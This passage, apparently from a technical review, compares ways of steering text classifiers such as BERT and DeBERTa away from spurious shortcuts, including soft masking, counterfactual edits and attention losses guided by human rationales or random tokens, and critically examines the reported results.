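The three tokens may be good evidence, such as "excellent" in a film review, so Li and colleagues do not mask them in every text. A small network tries to predict the label from the three tokens alone, and the more confident its prediction, the more likely the program is to mask them. They call this soft masking, and use "hard masking" for masking the tokens in every text. The program scales the confidence scores within each batch from 0 to 1, so the text with the highest score always has its tokens masked, even if no text in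 the batch contains a shortcut.

They tested the method on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, a set of question pairs labelled by whether they ask the same thing. Each task also has test sets in which common shortcuts fail:

| Task | Test set | BERT | Soft masking | Hard masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS (misleading word overlap) | 62.4% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
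| MNLI | hard subset | 77.0% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| FEVER | ordinary | 85.6% | 86.4% | 85.4% |
| FEVER | Symmetric 1 | 55.1% | 59.2% | 55.1% |
| FEVER | Symmetric 2 | 63.1% | 66.4% | 64.9% |
| QQP | ordinary | 91.0% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| QQP | PAWS (misleading word overlap) | 33.5% | 41.8% | 41.2% |

Soft masking improved accuracy on every difficult test set and barely lowered it on the ordinary ones. Reweighting the training examples, an older method, also reached 68.6% on HANS, but its ordinary MNLI accuracy was three points lower. On PAWS, reweighting reached 57.4%, well above Li and colleagues' 41.8%, but it lost almost six points on ordinary question pairs. Li and colleagues' score is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so their classifier still relied heavily on word overlap.

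However, the experiment has no control that masks three random tokens, which might also have helped, as random masking did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues tried leaving uninformative frequent words unmasked, and accuracy on the difficult sets changed by at most 0.3 points.

It is also doubtful that the small network detects shortcuts. It predicted MNLI labels from three tokens with 97% accuracy, while BERT reached 84.5% with whole sentence pairs from the ordinary test. Li and colleagues attribute this to strong shortcuts in the three tokens, but a more likely explanation is that information about the label leaked into the network's input. The program used the correct label to choose the tokens, and the test pairs came from MNLI's training set, on which the first BERT had already trained.

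### Edits that change the label

Counterfactual edits, which change the reason for the label and the label with it, work well if they cover all the genuine reasons.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that a classifier can learn to ignore relevant words that editors leave unchanged. For example, a premise might describe a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, with the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". "Two" then occurs once under each label, just as an irrelevant word would, so the pair does not teach a classifier to check numbers. The classifier may then mislabel a hypothesis that mentions three children.

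A proof for a linear model with normally distributed features shows that the model learns to ignore the spurious features if the edits change every genuine one. If the edits change only some genuine features, the model also treats the unchanged ones as spurious. When the genuine and spurious features had equal total strength, training on the edited data gave a larger error than training on unedited data whenever the edits covered less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

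The same thing happened with real edits to SNLI. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edited pairs in which editors had only inserted words. It was more accurate on new insertions than after training on 1,400 unedited pairs (79.3% compared with 74.9%), but less accurate on pairs in which editors had added or removed a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%). Using several kinds of edits in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI.

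Counterfactual data can strengthen a shortcut. Editors often wrote contradictions by adding "not" or "no", so negation predicted "contradiction" more strongly in the edited data than in the original. Joshi and He tested classifiers on pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions. Training on counterfactual data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on an artificial test set and from 63.3% to 55.7% on such pairs from MNLI. The edits also made word overlap a stronger sign of entailment, but both classifiers already scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where that shortcut fails.

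The benefits were largest with little data and a weaker model. On MNLI, counterfactual data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. In one comparison, it raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Lu and colleagues found similar results for sentiment. Adding 1,707 handwritten counterfactuals to the full set of reviews changed accuracy by −1.8 to +0.2 points on the four other sources.

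### Counterfactuals written by language models

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, edits the premise rather than the hypothesis to avoid strengthening the negation shortcut. A program first finds pairs of adjacent words in SNLI hypotheses that are strongly associated with one label. For example, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 contradiction examples and in no examples with another label. GPT-5 mini then makes a small change to the premise that reverses the label, so "nobody is" occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction in the new data. Two language models check every edit, and the program discards any edit for which their results differ.

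Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. Each epoch also included a new random sample of SNLI pairs, as large as the edited and original pairs combined, to keep the model from forgetting the original task. The model's consistency, the share of cases where it got both the original and the edited pair right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

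The same procedure produced the test set and the training data, so a classifier might do well on the test without properly comparing the two sentences. "Nobody is" always goes with contradiction in the original pairs and with entailment in the edited ones. If the language model's edits have a recognisable style, a classifier could learn to use that style to tell which pairs were edited, and then predict the label from "nobody is". Edits written by people would be a better test.

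### How edits go wrong

Edits can produce text that no one would write. In one of Lu and colleagues' copies, "I recommended this film a lot" becomes "I recommended you film a lot". A few such sentences probably do little harm, but a classifier may learn to ignore a word in broken sentences while still relying on it in normal ones. Zaidan and colleagues warned that deletions could confuse software that analyses grammar, and suggested a mask symbol instead. The symbol causes a similar problem, because it never appears in the texts that the finished classifier labels.

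New artefacts are harder to notice. If users mark "performances" only in positive reviews, all the edited copies will be positive, and any trace of editing will predict the positive label. The replacement words can also become shortcuts, as "costumes" did in the calculation above. A developer can reduce both risks by editing equal numbers of texts from each class and choosing replacements that are common in both. When Lu and colleagues increased the number of edited copies from 350 to 1,150, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on tweets and 1.7 on SST-2, and they suspect that the edits had introduced new spurious patterns.

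The replacement can also preserve the shortcut it is meant to remove. A language model that fills in words to fit the context will often produce a near-synonym, such as "movie" for "film". BERT and RoBERTa represent such words similarly, so the change may have little effect on the classifier. Taking the replacement from another text of the same class, one of CAIPI's options, is also risky because a word from another positive review may itself be spurious.

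Finally, an edit may leave other spurious words in place. Suppose a positive review contains "excellent", "performances" and the name of a popular director. A support vector machine like the one above gives each a weight of 0.33. The user marks the two irrelevant words, and the program makes two copies of the review, deleting a different marked word from each. The weight of "excellent" rises to 0.67, but the other two stay at 0.33 because each copy still contains one of them. If the program instead deletes both from a single copy, their weights fall to zero. CAIPI changes one marked word per copy, whereas Lu and colleagues' correction step replaces all the rejected phrases together.

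## Steering attention away from irrelevant tokens

A developer can also add a loss on the model's attention weights without changing the texts. This adds little computation because the model already computes the weights, but information about an irrelevant token can still reach the prediction through other parts of the model.

### One weight per token

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a text of n tokens, every head computes an n-by-n table of weights. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens, so the weights in a row add up to 1. A loss needs a single weight per token, so the developer has to choose among these rows.

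The usual choice is the row of the classification marker. Herrewijnen and colleagues take this row from the last layer and average it over the heads. If one head gives "performances" a weight of 0.60 and another gives it 0.20, the average is 0.40. *Disagreeing Rationales* also tests an average over all the rows, which measures how much attention a token receives from the whole text.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that supervising any single attention head in layers 6 to 11 gives nearly the same results. This is convenient for developers, but it may also mean that supervising one head leaves the others largely unchanged.

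### Attention mass and target distributions

The attention-mass loss adds up the weights on all the tokens outside the rationale:

$$L_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \notin R} a_t$$

Here R is the rationale and $a_t$ is the weight on token t. Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted this loss from *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues. As that title suggests, the main objection to the method is that attention-based explanations can be deceptive.

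Other losses compare the weights with a target distribution. The developer gives each rationale token a 1 and every other token a 0, then converts these values into weights that add up to 1, often with a softmax:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\lambda r_t}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda r_k}}$$

where $r_t$ is the 1 or 0 and λ sets how strongly the target favours the rationale. The loss is then the squared error, the absolute error or the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between weights and target.

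Take the five tokens of "The performances were excellent." with "excellent" as the rationale, and ignore the markers that BERT adds. With λ at 1, the target is 0.40 for "excellent" and 0.15 for each of the others. The table compares the two kinds of loss for four patterns of attention:

| Pattern | the | performances | were | excellent | full stop | Attention mass | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
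| Before supervision | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Shifted to the full stop | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| Equal to the target | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
| All on the rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.089 |

Attention mass is the same in the first two rows because it depends only on the total attention given to tokens outside the rationale. It is lowest when "excellent" receives all the attention. Squared error is lowest when attention matches the target, which still puts 60% of the attention on irrelevant tokens, and it penalises the model for giving "the" too little attention.

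The attention-mass loss acts more strongly on irrelevant tokens that receive more attention. Let M be the total weight outside the rationale, 0.70 in the first row. If a single head produces the weights, the derivative of M with respect to an irrelevant token's score is $a_t(1-M)$. This is 0.12 for "performances" and 0.015 for "the", so training pushes the score for "performances" down eight times as hard.

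In long texts, the softmax target barely favours the rationale. The film reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues use have 489 tokens on average, of which 33 belong to the rationale. With λ at 1, the whole rationale gets only 16% of the target, compared with 7% if attention were spread evenly. A larger λ would increase the rationale's share.

Long texts also make some losses tiny. When a typical weight is 0.002, its squared error is only a few millionths. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore multiply the attention loss by a factor equal to an untrained model's cross-entropy divided by its attention loss. For BERT on film reviews, this factor is 0.42 for attention mass and about 54 million for squared error. Comparisons that give every loss the same weight, as ER-TEST did, may partly measure how strongly each loss influences training.

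### Other ways to set the target

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (*HateXplain*, 2020) used attention targets that reflect disagreement among annotators. They averaged the marks of two or three annotators, so a word marked by one of three got a value of 0.33, and then applied a softmax whose sharpness they tuned on held-out posts. Harmless posts have no rationale, so the researchers gave every token in those posts the same target.

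Giving every token in a harmless post the same attention target matters for shortcuts, because the loss then penalises BERT for attending too much to a group name. In a post of 20 tokens, the target for each is 0.05. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* leaves harmless posts out of the attention loss, so it lacks this penalty. In offensive posts, the loss can pull attention towards a group name, because "white" is one of the three most common content words in their rationales.

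Mathew and colleagues found that models trained with rationales showed less unintended bias towards the targeted communities. One of their bias measures is how reliably a classifier ranks toxic posts that don't mention a community above harmless posts that do. They did not include a random-token control.

In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) started from a general list of sentiment words and adjusted the attention targets for each text. Their program sets the attention on one listed word to zero, rescales the other weights and predicts the label again. If the probabilities change by less than 0.3, it halves the word's target score. It later retrains the classifier with the adjusted targets. With an older recurrent network on IMDb reviews, accuracy was 88.1% without attention supervision, 89.3% with the word list and 90.1% with the adjusted targets.

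This rule may reinforce a shortcut the network has already learned. For example, if the network relies on "performances", removing the attention on "excellent" changes little, so the program lowers the target for the one word that should decide the label.

A third approach needs neither rationales nor lists. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes training BERT to spread its attention, which means raising the entropy

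$$H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t$$

In the five-token example, H is 1.35 before supervision, 1.61 with equal weights and zero when one token gets all the attention. The method spreads attention in the rows of ordinary tokens too. The reasoning is that a word such as "girl" takes little meaning from its context if it attends mainly to itself, and that spreading its attention should make the model read the word together with its neighbours.

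Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tried the opposite, lowering the entropy to concentrate attention on a few words. In a recurrent network for sentence pairs, this made the attention weights match human rationales better, up to a point. With a stronger penalty, the network attended to "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other, and its F1 score fell from about 0.815 to 0.793. Supervising attention directly with human rationales was more stable on hate speech and restaurant reviews, though it also reduced accuracy on sentence pairs. Nguyen and colleagues chose recurrent networks because their first experiments with BERT-like models suggested they were unlikely to find one layer or head with plausible attention.

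### Random tokens on ordinary data

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens a developer favours. They trained BERT and its successor DeBERTa with five attention losses, using either the human rationale or the same number of random tokens. The random tokens came from outside the rationale wherever the text was long enough. This control is demanding because it trains the model to attend to the wrong words.

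The four datasets were film reviews, the short review excerpts in SST, the HateXplain posts, and VAST, a set of reader comments labelled as for or against a topic. Training sets ranged from 100 texts to the full data, and each result is an average over three random starts. The table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on 500 film reviews, with Yelp as the out-of-distribution test.

| Attention loss | Film reviews, human | Film reviews, random | Yelp, human | Yelp, random |
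|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Order Loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Without attention supervision, BERT scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp. Averaged over the five losses, human rationales raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Random tokens raised them to 0.87 and 0.74, so nearly all of the benefit came from having an attention loss rather than from the human choice of tokens.

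The unsupervised scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.17, which suggests that some runs had barely learned the task. With all 1,472 reviews, BERT reached 0.92 without the attention losses, and adding them made little difference.

The other datasets are less informative. The VAST test set has only 21 texts, so a single text changes accuracy by almost five percentage points. For HateXplain, the published table of BERT's ordinary scores is identical to the one for SST, apparently by mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues report better results on new sources for every dataset except HateXplain.

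DeBERTa had less room to improve, since it already scored 0.91 when trained on 100 film reviews. With that many reviews, Order Loss prevented it from learning the task. When DeBERTa was trained on all the film reviews, attention supervision lowered its F1 score on one set of product reviews from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54, whether the supervision used human rationales or random tokens.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the attention loss works mainly as noise that hinders overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Without the attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With it, neither model overfitted during the test, and the curves for human and random tokens looked similar.

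This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that noise caused the gains on real labels. A heavily weighted second loss could slow memorisation simply by competing with the first.

### Planted punctuation

Ordinary reviews contain many words that a classifier could use, so Herrewijnen and colleagues also planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. They tested each model on reviews with the same shortcut, reviews with the shortcut flipped, and reviews with their original punctuation.

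In the table for BERT, the first number in each cell is the F1 score with human rationales and the second is the score with random tokens:

| Attention loss | Flipped, 25% altered | Flipped, 50% altered | Clean, 50% altered | Clean, 75% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Attention mass | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.62 |
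| Absolute error | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.43 |
| Squared error | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| Order Loss | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.77 |

With 75% of the reviews altered, squared error with human rationales raised the clean score from 0.55 to 0.83, while squared error with random tokens raised it to only 0.57. Human rationales were also clearly better than random tokens with two of the other losses, and at least slightly better with attention mass. Only Order Loss worked as well with random tokens as with human rationales.

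The flipped scores are much less encouraging. With 75% altered, they stayed between 0.00 and 0.01 under every loss. An F1 score of zero means that BERT got every flipped review wrong. Human rationales had taught BERT to recognise sentiment when the punctuation gave no useful signal, but BERT still followed the punctuation over the rest of the text when it pointed to the wrong label.

The attention loss may have been too weak in these runs. When half of the reviews were altered, giving it more weight clearly raised the flipped scores with human rationales. In their main experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the weight based on classification scores on held-out texts, a practice Ross and colleagues advise against when those texts contain the shortcut.

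DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation from the start:

| Attention loss | Flipped, 25% altered | Flipped, 50% altered | Flipped, 75% altered | Clean, 75% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Attention mass | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Absolute error | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
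| Order Loss | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

The table leaves out squared error because the published scores for human and random tokens are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

For DeBERTa, random tokens matched human rationales on clean reviews and came close on most of the flipped sets. Human rationales had the clearest advantage with absolute error, but the three runs varied so much that the difference at 25% is smaller than its standard error. The high flipped scores for Order Loss at 75% are also misleading, because its clean score dropped to about 0.7 and a model that fails to learn the task also fails to learn the shortcut.

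### What the random tokens left out

Herrewijnen and colleagues never let the program pick exclamation marks or question marks as random tokens. Human rationales highlight words and phrases that express an opinion, so they presumably also contain few of these marks. Under the attention-mass loss, for example, nearly all the attention on the shortcut counts towards the penalty in both versions.

Both versions of BERT therefore had a signal to attend less to the punctuation, but only the human rationales helped much. In this setting, marking the shortcut as irrelevant was apparently not enough, and BERT also had to be directed to better evidence. This raises doubts about pure counterexample supervision, in which the developer names only the tokens to ignore.

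The exclusion probably had a small effect. Without it, the program would have picked about 7% of the marks in an average review, or one or two marks in a review of 20 sentences. The control would have been slightly weaker without the exclusion, so the exclusion is unlikely to have caused the human rationales' advantage.

A bigger problem is that the random version steers attention away from the rationale as well as the punctuation. The experiment therefore compares sending attention to good evidence with sending it to arbitrary words, and does not isolate the effect of steering it away from the shortcut. Penalising attention only on exclamation and question marks, and leaving the other weights free, would have measured that effect directly.

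The experiment also tested a loss based on attention entropy, which performed much like no supervision. This is weak evidence against the entropy method, because Herrewijnen and colleagues applied it only to the classification marker in the last layer and reported negative balancing factors for it. If they used the formula as printed, those factors would have made training concentrate attention instead of spreading it.

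### Attention that changes while reliance stays

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) examined whether a model with more plausible attention also relies more on the rationale. They trained BigBird on SST, with 15 random starts per method, and compared its explanations under several attribution methods.

Some of these methods cover the whole model. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. ALTI and DecompX also track the vectors that the weights multiply, and DecompX includes the remaining parts of each layer. The first five rows of the table show agreement with human rationales, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last two rows show F1 scores on new sources.

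| Measure | No supervision | Attention loss | Attention loss, forced low | Rollout loss, forced low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
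| F1 on Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

The ordinary attention loss more than doubled agreement for last-layer attention, raised it somewhat for ALTI, and left it almost unchanged for the other three measures. In a layer-by-layer comparison, the change appeared only in the top layer.

The five-token example shows how this can happen. By the last layer, each position holds information from the whole text. If the lower layers copy information about "performances" into the position of "excellent", the classification marker can give "excellent" all of its attention and still receive the shortcut. The supervised weights then look perfect, but the prediction still depends on "performances".

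The rollout loss is harder to satisfy in this way because rollout covers every layer. But training on an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses left the rollout loss high, and agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues then required the attribution loss to stay near the lowest value they had reached by training on that loss alone. Under this constraint, all the attribution methods shifted towards the rationale, but F1 fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points on SST and the new sources. The same constraint on input times gradient lowered the score on long film reviews to 75.8, and only about a third of the runs trained successfully.

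Incomplete rationales could explain some of the lost accuracy. None of these tests reversed a shortcut, so the loss does not show that reliance on shortcuts increased.

The small gain from ordinary attention supervision also fits the noise explanation. On long film reviews, the average rose by 2.1 points while the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to having fewer runs that transfer badly.

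Still, a classifier's behaviour can change even when its attributions barely do. Herrewijnen and colleagues also measured agreement between human rationales and SHAP attributions. For BERT with 75% of the reviews altered, squared error on human rationales raised the clean F1 score by 0.28, but SHAP's agreement rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. An average over all the tokens of long reviews can evidently miss a large change in what a classifier can do.

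### Mixed results on new topics

Kamp and colleagues supervised the last-layer attention of four models of similar size. Two of them, BERT and ModernBERT, attend to the whole text, while Pythia and GPT-Neo attend only to earlier tokens. The most relevant task was to decide whether a sentence contains an argument, with different topics in training and testing. Classifiers often learn topic vocabulary in this task instead of the structure of an argument. The table gives the F1 score without supervision and the relative change with it:

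| Model | Arguments on new topics, before | Change | HateXplain, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.692 | +14% | 0.660 | +1% |
| Pythia | 0.712 | −7% | 0.582 | +7% |
| ModernBERT | 0.702 | −3% | 0.499 | +22% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.674 | −3% | 0.542 | +2% |

BERT's score on new topics rose to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it reached on familiar topics without supervision. None of the other models benefited, which is puzzling if BERT's gain came from relying less on topic words. On hate speech, ModernBERT gained the most, having started with the lowest score. Kamp and colleagues used mostly default training settings, so the attention loss may have compensated for settings that suited some models badly. They ran no control with random tokens to separate this possibility from an effect of the rationales.

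For HateXplain, including every word that any annotator marked in the rationale generally worked at least as well as including only the words that all of them marked. With the broader rationale, training pushes the model to ignore fewer of the words that annotators disagreed about.

### Noise or guidance

On ordinary data, noise explains most of what Herrewijnen and colleagues observed. Random tokens produced nearly the same gains, the gains were largest with little data, and the shuffled-label test showed less memorisation. Attribution-Guided Masking has a similar problem, because its random-token version came close to the full method.

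When 75% of the training reviews had planted punctuation, BERT's clean scores, averaged over the five losses, were 0.77 with human rationales, 0.60 with random tokens and 0.55 without supervision. Both kinds of supervision added noise, so noise does not explain the 0.17 difference between them, which must have come from the choice of tokens or from chance. Chance is hard to judge with three runs, especially as the published standard deviations for the clean scores repeat those for the reviews with the shortcut. But large differences with three separate losses make chance less likely.

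The two results are compatible. Guiding BERT's attention adds little beyond the effect of noise when good evidence is easy to find. But when a shortcut already predicts most of the labels, cross-entropy puts little pressure on BERT to learn the sentiment words, and human rationales add that pressure. The flipped scores show that BERT can learn those words and still base its predictions on the punctuation.

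Constraining every layer might change that. Herrewijnen and colleagues tried attention rollout and saw no significant difference, but Ferreira and colleagues found that an ordinary rollout loss barely changes the model unless training forces the loss down. Neither group tested that stronger version on a flipped test set.
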